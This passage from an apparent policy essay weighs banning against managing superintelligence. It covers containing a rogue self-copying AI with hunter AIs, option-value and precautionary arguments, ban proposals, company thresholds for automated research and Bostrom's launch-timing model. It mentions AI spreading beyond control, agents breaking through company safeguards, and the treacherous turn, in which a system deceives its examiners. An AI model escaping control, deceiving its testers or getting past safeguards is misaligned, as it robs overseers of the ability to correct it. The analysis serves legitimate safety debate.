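Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second half of the exercise, because the AI had already spread so far. Their view is weak evidence of the real odds, since Smith and colleagues had written that spread into the scenario. The exercises are better evidence of what experienced people would find missing: a quick way to identify the attacker, communications that the AI couldn't have compromised, backups for essential services, a private channel to China and a plan.

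### Would planning and friendly AI change the outcome?

Governments could prepare everything on that list in advance, which is the best reply to Vermeer's pessimism. He concedes that prior coordination could make other responses possible, such as many local shutdowns at the same time, which would do less damage than one global measure. The Conficker group showed that such coordination can work when it persuaded organisations in more than a hundred countries to act against the same program, although it had to build that cooperation during the outbreak.

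He also points out that defenders could have far more computing power. A rogue AI might have to rely on what it could steal from scattered devices, while a hunter/killer AI could use whole data centres. If a hunter's abilities depend on its computing power, this advantage might make up for the restrictions that keep it under control.

AI tools could make a large difference even if the hunters were far from perfect. Suppose copies double every three days and people working without AI remove 5% of them a day. The number of copies then grows by about 20% a day. If AI tools raise the removal rate to 25%, the number falls by more than 5% a day, and a million copies are down to the last one in about eight months, without anyone having to find 99.9% of them at once.

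More computing power could help defenders analyse the rogue AI, find the flaws it uses and write fixes, but it would not give them permission to enter other people's computers. The Conficker worm survived for years after a fix existed because owners didn't install it. Hunters could break in and clean the machines anyway. In 2003, an unknown programmer tried this by releasing Welchia, a worm that removed another worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's fix. Welchia produced so much traffic that it slowed or blocked many networks, including the US Navy's. An AI version of Welchia would act on computers in countries that hadn't agreed to it, when their governments might already be wondering who was attacking them.

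The hunters' advantage in computing power could also disappear. Geo News reports that, according to Anthropic, small models that spread through household devices might later get into data-centre processors. They would then be running on the same kind of hardware as the hunters. Acting early is therefore especially valuable, which is a good reason to decide in advance who may release a hunter and on whose machines.

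Against a weak AI that spreads slowly, this sort of preparation would probably keep the number of copies low. Some might survive for decades, which would be unpleasant, but people already live with computer viruses. Anthropic recommends making systems harder to infect while preparing for a world in which such programs are "here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

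To counter the AI in Vermeer's worst case, the defenders would need an AI of similar strength that reliably did what they wanted. They might have one if a single careless developer had lost control of its AI while others had built theirs well. If nobody had learned how to make an AI that powerful obey, a larger data centre would only give the defenders a more powerful AI that they couldn't trust.

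## Why prevent superintelligence rather than manage it?

Every method of stopping a runaway AI works better against a weak AI than a strong one, and none looks reliable against a superintelligence that has spread. Many scientists, campaigners and politicians see this as a reason not to build one. Some of them would give up whole fields of research, while others would only stop companies from letting AI design its own successors. Their case also depends on more than the claim that nobody could stop a superintelligence afterwards.

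### The argument for prevention

In full, the argument has five premises:

1. Somebody may build superintelligence soon.
2. It may not share human aims.
3. If it didn't, people could not reverse the result.
4. Nobody can safely test this beforehand.
5. People can prevent anyone from building it.

*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) makes a case for preventing superintelligence. Miotti's campaign group, ControlAI, thinks superintelligence could arrive before 2030. In June 2026 OpenAI predicted recursive self-improvement with little human involvement by March 2028. Anthropic called this plausible but uncertain, and critics accused both companies of "fear-mongering", according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*. If these forecasts are too early, the case for prevention is less urgent but otherwise unchanged.

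Miotti argues that a superintelligence might not share our aims because developers cannot read the models they train. He cites an estimate by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside a model. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who vouches for a superintelligence's aims, but it doesn't show that the aims would be bad. In *Stop!*, a plea to AI researchers, Ralston (2026) compares our position to that of chimpanzees, which have no hope of taking the planet back from us. The comparison is loose, because chimpanzees had no part in designing people, whereas developers choose how to train their models.

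The case that a failure would be irreversible is strongest for superintelligence, which might leave nobody able to try again. It is less clear whether anyone could test for the danger first. The computer scientist Yampolskiy and the philosopher Tam Hunt argue in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023) that nobody could. They say that to control a superintelligence, people would have to explain its choices, predict them and verify that they had got both right. But only someone about as intelligent as the system could predict what it would do to reach its goals.

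Being unable to predict a superintelligence's actions is a weaker argument for prevention than it seems, because people need to predict whether the result will be good for them, which may not require predicting each step. A beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win, and patients trust surgeons whose work they couldn't follow. However, that trust in surgeons is based on thousands of earlier operations, and the first superintelligence would have no such record.

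The argument for preventing superintelligence depends as much on prevention being possible as on its other premises, because a failed ban would have drawbacks and prevent nothing. In *Chapter 8* of his book-length essay on keeping the future human, the physicist Aguirre (2025) insists that AI of human-level generality "is not inevitable". Miotti points to the small number of companies that make advanced chips and the visibility of large data centres as reasons that prevention is possible.

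### Irreversibility is not enough

The case for preventing superintelligence needs more than the claim that nobody could undo it, although people often shorten the argument to that. Permanence makes good outcomes better as well as bad outcomes worse, and a superintelligence that shared our aims might be as permanent as one that didn't. People already welcome some permanent changes. The health workers who eradicated smallpox in the 1970s wanted a permanent result, and hardly anyone regrets that they got one. Having a child is also something parents can't undo.

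A delay can also do permanent harm, for example to people who die of a disease that a superintelligence would have cured. So irreversibility alone can't settle whether to prevent superintelligence. The decision also depends on how likely a disaster is, how much people would lose by waiting, and whether they would learn anything in the meantime.

### What it is worth to wait

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) studied a problem similar to the one AI now raises. They asked when a society should develop a wild area if it doesn't yet know how much people will value the wilderness. If it preserves the area and later finds that few people care, it can still develop it, but if it develops the area and regrets it, it can't get the wilderness back. Developing now therefore gives up the chance to act on whatever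 people learn later. Arrow and Fisher showed that this loss matters even to a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk. The benefit of keeping a choice open is usually called option value.

Suppose a successful superintelligence is worth +100 to the world, a disaster is worth −1,000 and never building superintelligence is worth 0. Suppose also that building it carries a 10% chance of disaster.

- Building now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10.
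- Never building is worth 0.
- Waiting, at a cost of 5, for a test that reveals the danger is worth 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85, because people build only if the test shows that it is safe.

If people had to decide today, never building would be slightly better than building. They should wait for the test if they can, and they will probably end up building. Waiting is worth 85 more than the better of the two immediate choices.

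Now suppose a working off switch limits the loss to −20. Building now is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88, which is better than waiting. Failure is just as likely as before, but the damage is now small enough that people can learn from it. People normally develop new technology this way, by building it and learning from failures, so the case for prevention depends heavily on the doubts about isolation, off switches and recall.

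If no test will ever be possible, the only choice is between building and never building. With a chance of disaster p, building is worth 100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p, or 100 − 1,100p. Never building is worth 0, so it is better only if p is above about 9%.

The table shows how the values change with the chance of disaster. Never building is worth 0 in every row.

| Chance of disaster | Build now | Build now with a working off switch | Wait for a perfect test | Wait for a test that misses half of all dangers |
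|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 94 | 90 | 65 |
| 10% | −10 | 88 | 85 | 35 |
| 50% | −450 | 40 | 45 | −205 |
| 95% | −945 | −14 | 0 | −475 |

Without an off switch, waiting for a perfect test is the best choice at any chance of disaster between 0.5% and 95%, so people who disagree widely about the danger could still agree to wait. The argument supports a permanent ban less readily, because a ban also requires that no useful test can ever be developed and that the chance of disaster is above the threshold.

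A poor test narrows the range of risk estimates at which people would agree to wait for it. If the test misses half of all dangers, waiting is best only when the chance of disaster is between 1% and about 16%. If the chance of disaster is 50%, the test would have to catch more than 90% of dangers for waiting to be better than never building superintelligence. This may explain why people who think disaster is almost certain take little interest in testing, while people who put the chance at 10% think testing matters most.

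The length of the delay matters too. If each year of waiting reduced the value by 5, then at a 10% chance of disaster, spending ten years on a perfect test would leave a value of 40, and spending eighteen would leave nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, two of the forecasters who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, propose spreading development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo says this would give society longer to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence would bring. Their plan is closer to slow development than to a ban, but it also depends on people using the time well. If nobody studied the danger during a pause, people would lose just as much value by waiting and learn nothing about it.

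The example also assumes that nobody else builds a superintelligence during the wait, and that people can start waiting whenever they like. Miotti disputes the second assumption. He expects better algorithms and more efficient chips to shrink the hardware a project needs until inspectors could no longer find it, perhaps within a few years. If he is right, option value favours an early ban, even for people who are unsure they want one, because a government could lift a premature ban but might be unable to enforce a late one. This argument is weaker if bans tend to outlast the reasons for them, as laws often do.

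### Ruin

An average can be misleading when one of the possible outcomes is irreversible. Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes all his money on a bet that has a 90% chance of doubling it and a 10% chance of bankrupting him. Each bet multiplies his money by 1.8 on average. After twenty bets, his average wealth is about 127,000 times what he started with, but there is an 88% chance that he has nothing.

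Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle*, build a general rule on this kind of reasoning. They accept cost-benefit analysis for harms that are local and recoverable. But they argue that even a small risk is unacceptable when the harm could spread through a whole system and destroy it, because a society that keeps taking such risks will eventually be ruined.

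Recursive self-improvement fits this pattern better than a single launch, because each generation of AI is a new risk. If each one had a 1% chance of ending in ruin, the chance of avoiding ruin through fifty generations would be about 61%. This is a good argument against a company that defends every model by saying the risk from this one is tiny, but a weaker one against someone who thinks that a well-made superintelligence would end these repeated risks by preventing anyone from building a dangerous one.

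Yampolskiy and Hunt use the precautionary principle to shift the burden of proof from critics to companies, which would have to show that their AI is safe before releasing it. This matters because the evidence about a new model is often inconclusive, and whoever has the burden of proof then loses. But they go too far in rejecting any confidence that is "only probabilistic", since our confidence in vaccines and bridges is also probabilistic. A regulator has to choose how much confidence to require, and could reasonably require far more for superintelligence than for a bridge.

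### Can extreme stakes justify anything?

The 9% threshold comes from valuing disaster at −1,000. If extinction counts as −1 billion instead, never building is the better choice whenever the chance of disaster is above about one in ten million. Yampolskiy and Hunt encourage figures of this size because they follow the philosopher Toby Ord in counting everyone who might live over billions of years.

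Numbers like these can be used to justify almost anything. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared that it would destroy the Earth. Physicists had excellent evidence that it would not, but nobody could honestly put the chance at exactly zero, so the same arithmetic could have been used to argue against starting it. A government could also use it to justify a war over a data centre or permanent surveillance of every programmer. It could even justify rushing to build superintelligence, if that slightly improved our chance of surviving some other catastrophe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including precautions, because precautions carry risks of their own.

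In 2007, Yudkowsky gave the name "Pascal's mugging" to arguments that use a tiny probability of an enormous payoff to extract large concessions. He denies that his warnings about AI belong in this class, because he thinks disaster is likely. His reply is sound if the probability is high. Few people would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing, even if they considered only the passengers and not unborn generations. The case for prevention is more convincing without the astronomical numbers, but it then depends on good grounds for a figure like 10%, and expert estimates vary enormously.

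### From relinquishment to a limit on self-improvement

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the broadest of the well-known demands in his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He feared genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering on the scale of atoms), partly because their products might copy themselves. His remedy, quoted in a news report carried by the American policy institute IATP, was "relinquishment". He wanted people to hold back the most dangerous technologies by choosing not to seek some of the knowledge behind them. As a precedent, he pointed to the US government's decision to give up biological weapons, and he thought scientists would have to adopt strict codes of ethics.

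The inventor Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these technologies were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight. The philosopher Max More called global relinquishment "obviously unrealistic" in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*. Another problem with Joy's proposal is that the same knowledge often has harmless uses. For example, the mathematics behind a dangerous AI also helps doctors read scans. Most later campaigners have avoided this problem by opposing superintelligence and welcoming specialised AI. Ralston, for instance, wants more work on systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

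In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone, no matter who built it. They therefore want a worldwide halt that includes research on more efficient methods, because that research would let people build a superintelligence with fewer chips. They don't rule out ever building superintelligence, but they think people would first need a far deeper understanding than anyone has now.

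Readers who find that title overconfident may still have reason to accept much of the policy. In the worked example, a 20% chance of disaster is more than enough to justify forbidding anyone to build superintelligence while no test exists. Being nearly certain of disaster matters mainly when a promising test appears and people have to decide how far to trust it.

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in September, Miotti (2026) called on governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot". In his June article, he had proposed that the United States ban superintelligence at home and then seek an international agreement, with sanctions and export controls for countries that tried to build it anyway. He set no condition for lifting the ban. He argues that a law is needed because even a brilliant solution to the control problem would not stop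 another company from going ahead without it.

A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, proposes the same sequence for Britain. Like Miotti, it argues that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. That is true of states that believe nobody can control it, but a government that thinks its own engineers can has a strong interest in being first. The agreement would therefore depend on persuading such governments that they are wrong.

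The idea of banning superintelligence has reached legislatures in both the US and the UK, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. More than 70 British MPs and peers supported a bill by Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had also proposed powers to turn off data centres. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

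### The conditional ban

The demand with the most signatures, the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, is weaker. The institute published it on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the total at over 50,000.

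Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him alongside signatories who consider superintelligence unnecessary or immoral. Both groups could sign the call as worded, but they might disagree sharply if a convincing safety test were developed.

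Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. According to Marketing AI Institute, he concluded that enforcing the ban would require an officially approved place to develop superintelligence, presumably run by a group of governments. This would concentrate power in institutions that already have armies and police.

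This is a serious objection, and it exposes a conflict in the case for prevention. If nobody can ever test superintelligence safely beforehand, the signatories' condition can never be met and the conditional ban is really permanent. But if some evidence would be enough, the claim that nobody can test it is too strong. The most defensible position is probably that nobody can test it yet. Scientists could eventually agree that it would be safe, based on theory, better methods for reading models' internal calculations, and safety techniques that kept working as models became more capable. They might still be wrong about the first real superintelligence, but the table suggests that an imperfect test can be well worth having if the danger is moderate.

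Public support is a separate condition, and the public could reject a superintelligence that every expert considered safe. The public should be asked because a company doesn't bear most of the risk. Suppose that in the worked example a company would keep 10 of the 100 units of gain and could lose at most its own value, which is also 10. Building is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 to the company, but −10 to the world. The company's leaders would also suffer in a real catastrophe, but they may give this little weight if they expect a rival to go ahead anyway.

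In a poll released with the statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported unregulated development. Hardin reports that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% don't want a race to superintelligence. The figures don't establish that, because people who didn't support unregulated development may have no firm opinion. Still, a clear majority supported something close to the statement.

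### Limiting self-improvement alone

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wrote to governments and AI developers on 14 September 2026 that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change" (Jamaica Observer, *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*, 2026). He called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and objected to any single company choosing the risks everyone else must live with. He asked governments to require safeguards including reports of serious incidents and checks on what AI systems can do (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*, 2026).

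Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, Brakel (2026), wrote in *We must pressure AI companies* that Türk had urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately "until the research to make it safe has been done". Brakel endorsed this and asked governments to invest in technology for verifying how companies use their chips, which a later agreement between the US and China would need.

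A limit on AI self-improvement targets the process that could move too fast for anyone to react. It would leave existing models in use and wouldn't require a legal definition of superintelligence. But companies could still reach superintelligence with people doing more of the work, so a limit by itself would probably delay it rather than prevent it. Deciding where to set the limit is also hard when Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's model research under human supervision. A rule against AI choosing the next experiment would have very different effects from a rule against AI writing code.

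OpenAI accepts a version of the principle, saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". That is nearly the campaigners' condition, but the two sides disagree about who decides that it is safe and whether automated researchers under human supervision are already too close to that kind of autonomy. Rather than wait for companies or governments to decide, Ralston asked individual researchers in November 2026 to quit the work, arguing that finishing first has little benefit if the race ends in disaster. Companies could easily replace a few researchers who quit, though, and might lose the employees most likely to object.

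| Who | What they would forbid | When the ban could end |
|---|---|---|
| Joy (2000) | Development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of some knowledge | No stated condition |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Superintelligence anywhere, and research that makes it easier to build | After a far deeper understanding of AI |
| Miotti (2026) | Superintelligence in every country | No stated condition |
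| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Development of superintelligence | After scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Türk, as reported by Brakel, and the Future of Life Institute (2026) | Recursive self-improvement beyond some limit | After the research to make it safe |

### Does safety research speed up the danger?

Several of these demands depend on AI safety research, but Hunt has argued that such research makes matters worse. In *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, a Scientific American opinion article from the winter of 2023–24, he reasoned that any method of control will have gaps and that a superintelligence would exploit even a tiny one. In his view, safety research mainly encourages companies to keep going, in the belief that somebody will find a solution in time.

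Safety research can also make AI more useful and so more profitable. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them worried about safety, published a way of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI later used this approach to turn a program that continued text into ChatGPT, which started the commercial race.

The worked example shows how safety research could increase the danger. At a 10% chance of disaster, building is worth −10, so a careful developer with no test to wait for doesn't build. If research reduces the chance to 8%, building is worth 12, so the developer goes ahead, and the world's risk rises from zero to 8%. But if the developer was going to build anyway, the same research reduces the risk from 10% to 8%. Hunt's argument therefore depends on his assumption that companies would hold back without the reassurance. Competition makes that doubtful,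 although safety work may well make it easier for a company to recruit staff and avoid regulation.

Jan Leike, then in charge of AI safety at OpenAI, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect and that the question is whether a method is "good enough". Hunt's co-author on the Russian roulette article also expects any method to have gaps, but guessed that research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to 2%. Hunt thought an increase from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more realistic. On either estimate, building such an AI would be reckless, and the research would help only if somebody built one anyway.

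However, a delay has little point without safety research. That research has to produce the test that makes waiting worth 85, so a conditional ban that also stopped the research would never end. Yampolskiy and Hunt seem to accept this, since they said in 2023 that they would support OpenAI if it stopped developing more powerful models and spent all its computing power on aligning limited ones. They object to doing safety research while the race continues.

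OpenAI wants to build supervised AI researchers and direct part of the resulting speed-up towards safety. This might produce a good safety test sooner, but an AI that can do safety research can probably also help design its successor. Some kinds of safety work are easier to defend than others. A better way of detecting hidden goals could give a regulator grounds to stop a project, while a method that makes a model more obedient mostly gives its developer a better product to sell.

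## What is the case for managing the process instead?

People who favour management rarely deny that superintelligence could be dangerous, and some of them run the companies trying to build it. They think that the drawbacks of a ban would be too great or that it would break down, and that people will learn to make advanced AI safe mainly by working on it. Their proposals range from a halt much like a ban to defences that would let development continue at full speed.

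### An option to pause

Anthropic made one version of this case in its statement on self-improvement of 4 June 2026, arguing that its models were taking over the work of building their successors. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase. Anthropic also gives each new model the same test of making a small AI training program run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026.

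The evidence on judgement was more mixed. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

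One experiment supports the hope that automated research would speed up safety work too. Anthropic had AI agents research how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, and the computing cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

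Anthropic concluded that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. It expected to join a pause if other leading developers verifiably paused too. Somebody would have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic could have stopped alone immediately, but it argued that this would achieve much less because another company would take the lead.

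Critics doubted that the company meant it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, notes that Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public only days earlier. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told him there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, if only because Elon Musk would never agree to one. In its *Statement* (2026), the Future of Life Institute recalled that nobody had heeded its 2023 request for a pause. Those who favour prevention would rather have a law than an option to pause that nobody has used in three years.

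### How much time a lead can buy

Musk did agree, at least in words. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September arguing that companies needed to pace the development of their models. Amodei warned that rogue agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Within nine hours, Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had all endorsed his general approach.

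Their employees had asked for something similar in July. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 people at leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They explained that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likewise explained that every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but none can risk going first.

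Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. Suppose American companies are six months ahead. If they stop completely, their rivals catch up in six months. If they work at half speed, their rivals catch up in a year, but by then the Americans have also done six months' worth of work. Either way, the total delay is six months. To gain more time without falling behind, they need China to slow down too.

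David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, objected that slowing down would help adversaries catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

*Charbel Raphael's Shortform* makes a related argument from the other side of the debate. A company gives up nothing by publishing a safety standard, so the standard is weak evidence of what it would do when stopping hurts. A pause is better evidence because the company has to give something up. By this test the companies had done a little, though not enough to slow the whole industry. Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training after the summer's break-ins, according to Fortune (2026), and Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

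### Thresholds for automated research

Pacing needs a rule for when to slow down, and the leading companies have written such rules for themselves. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, AI self-improvement reaches a "High" level when a model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. OpenAI must then meet stricter security standards. The "Critical" level is fully automated AI research. Two signs of it are a superhuman research agent and a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, for several months running. At that point OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

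Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, once AI could do all the work of a junior remote researcher, the company had to show how it would handle the risk of misaligned goals. Once AI could make two years of progress in one, the company had to protect the weights against more capable thieves. Google DeepMind's framework also recommended stronger security for AI that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost.

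Companies can apply these rules without waiting for a treaty, and the rules target self-improvement directly. But stronger security mainly stops people from stealing a model, and does much less to stop the company from going too fast.

OpenAI's rule could also take effect late. If the company needed three months to confirm that research was running at five times its old pace, it would by then have made fifteen months of progress at the old pace. The sign based on a superhuman research agent could come sooner, but only if somebody recognised that the agent was superhuman. METR's review in November found it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed an early-warning threshold almost four months earlier.

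Competition can also weaken companies' safety rules. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training on its own if its safeguards weren't ready. Both policies make sense for a company that thinks stopping alone would do no good. But they also let the least careful serious competitor strongly influence how careful the others are, which is the main reason campaigners want the thresholds set in law.

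### Public oversight

The companies say they want that too, up to a point. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI supports mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do, and state laws until Congress acts. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei, Altman and Hassabis broadly agree that outsiders should test the most advanced models before release, and that some organization should be able to limit access to models that are too dangerous. All three want the United States to set the terms.

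Altman and Amodei disagree about how strict the body should be. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Altman proposed an international forum to set standards, while Amodei prefers something closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether an aircraft may fly.

Governments have made their own proposal. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published on 21 September, national leaders called for:

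1. mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks;
2. common standards and shared reports of serious safety incidents, with scientific help for countries in every region;
3. a possible international institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. By the next day, leaders or ministers from 21 countries had signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, notes that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

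The call improves on company rules because the public bears much of the risk and would have some say in it. But the two countries with the leading AI companies have not signed, so the signatories can mostly control only what those companies sell in the signatories' own markets. Testing before deployment might also miss models that a company uses only internally, such as the one mainly behind the Hugging Face break-in.

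Bringing states together could also take too long if AI improved itself quickly, so the institution would be much more useful if its members decided beforehand what they would do when AI crossed a threshold. Campaigners for prevention would ask why states that can agree on a response in advance should wait for the danger to arrive.

### Making society harder to damage

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject much of this debate in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will face similar delays and that people will keep control of it through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system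 may do.

They also argue that the best place to stop harm is often outside the model. An AI that writes a persuasive email can't tell whether somebody will use it for marketing or fraud, but a spam filter or a bank can look for other signs of fraud. They therefore favour resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, over attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands. They think such attempts are fragile because a single leak defeats them and because a flaw in one of those few models affects everyone who relies on it.

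Events in 2026 count against part of this argument. AI research has sped up a great deal, and agents have broken through ordinary safeguards at several companies. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the breaches were failures of basic security, which resilience is supposed to fix, and that progress inside a laboratory is different from change outside it. Anthropic agrees on the second point, observing in its June statement that even very intelligent AI would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use.

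AI can also help with the defences. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks. Engineers then struggled to repair them fast enough, so the benefit depends on people and money as well as better models.

Resilience works best when an attacker can make only a limited number of attempts. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts to break into a power company, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The attacker has a 63% chance of getting in at least once. If better security makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, that chance falls to about 10%. But an AI that could make a million attempts would still almost certainly get in.

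For that reason, campaigners for prevention don't regard resilience as an answer to superintelligence, which might also find kinds of attack that nobody had prepared for. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is useful to plan for, and they don't claim that defences would hold against it. So the two sides disagree mostly about what AI will become, and people who are unsure still have good reason to want resilience. Backup systems and quick repairs would help against criminals using today's models and would make switching off a dangerous AI less disruptive.

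### What delay costs

Those who want to wait also have to count the people who die in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. A superintelligence that shared human aims might cure most of what kills them. So he rejects Yampolskiy and Hunt's comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

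His simplest calculation considers only people alive today. They have about 40 more years to live on average. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Building superintelligence at once therefore lengthens the average life if

(1 − chance of disaster) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever the chance of disaster is below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended people's remaining lives only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

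Few people face a choice between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research continues. Let m be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), n the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p the chance that launching today would kill everyone, and s the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. The wait that gives people alive today the most years of life is

t = (1/s) × ln[p(m + s) / (m − n)],

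and if the answer is negative, they should launch at once.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. At a 50% risk, a year's work removes 5 percentage points. During that year, 2.5% of people would die of ordinary causes, but they would have had a 50% chance of dying in the disaster anyway, so the loss from waiting is only about 1.25 points. At a 20% risk, the gain and the loss are both about 2 points, so waiting is hardly worthwhile. In the model, it is best at this rate of progress to launch once the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%.

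Bostrom adds that people should usually wait longer if they value the near future more than the distant future, but should wait less if life after superintelligence would be much better. He also argues that the old, the sick and the poor would tend to gain from an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait.

He thinks safety research would go fastest once developers had a launch-ready system to study. In his example, this research reduces risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and 25% a year for the year after that. This cuts the risk by nearly half in about sixteen months, compared with about six years at a rate of 10% a year. He therefore suggests moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, a plan he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

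This plan requires a system that people can study safely, even though it could become superintelligent. Bostrom's earlier work on the treacherous turn explains why such a system might behave well in every test. If it could escape or deceive its examiners, the most productive period for safety research would also be one of the most dangerous. His rates of progress are also assumptions, and nobody has measured how fast the risk falls.

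The constant death rate also overstates how many people would die in the first years of waiting. A rate of 2.5% a year gives the correct average of 40 remaining years of life, but the deaths Bostrom cites are only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people aren't old. If the rate starts there and rises to 0.9% over ten years as today's population ages, then with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about ten years instead of eight months. The risk at launch is then about 7%.

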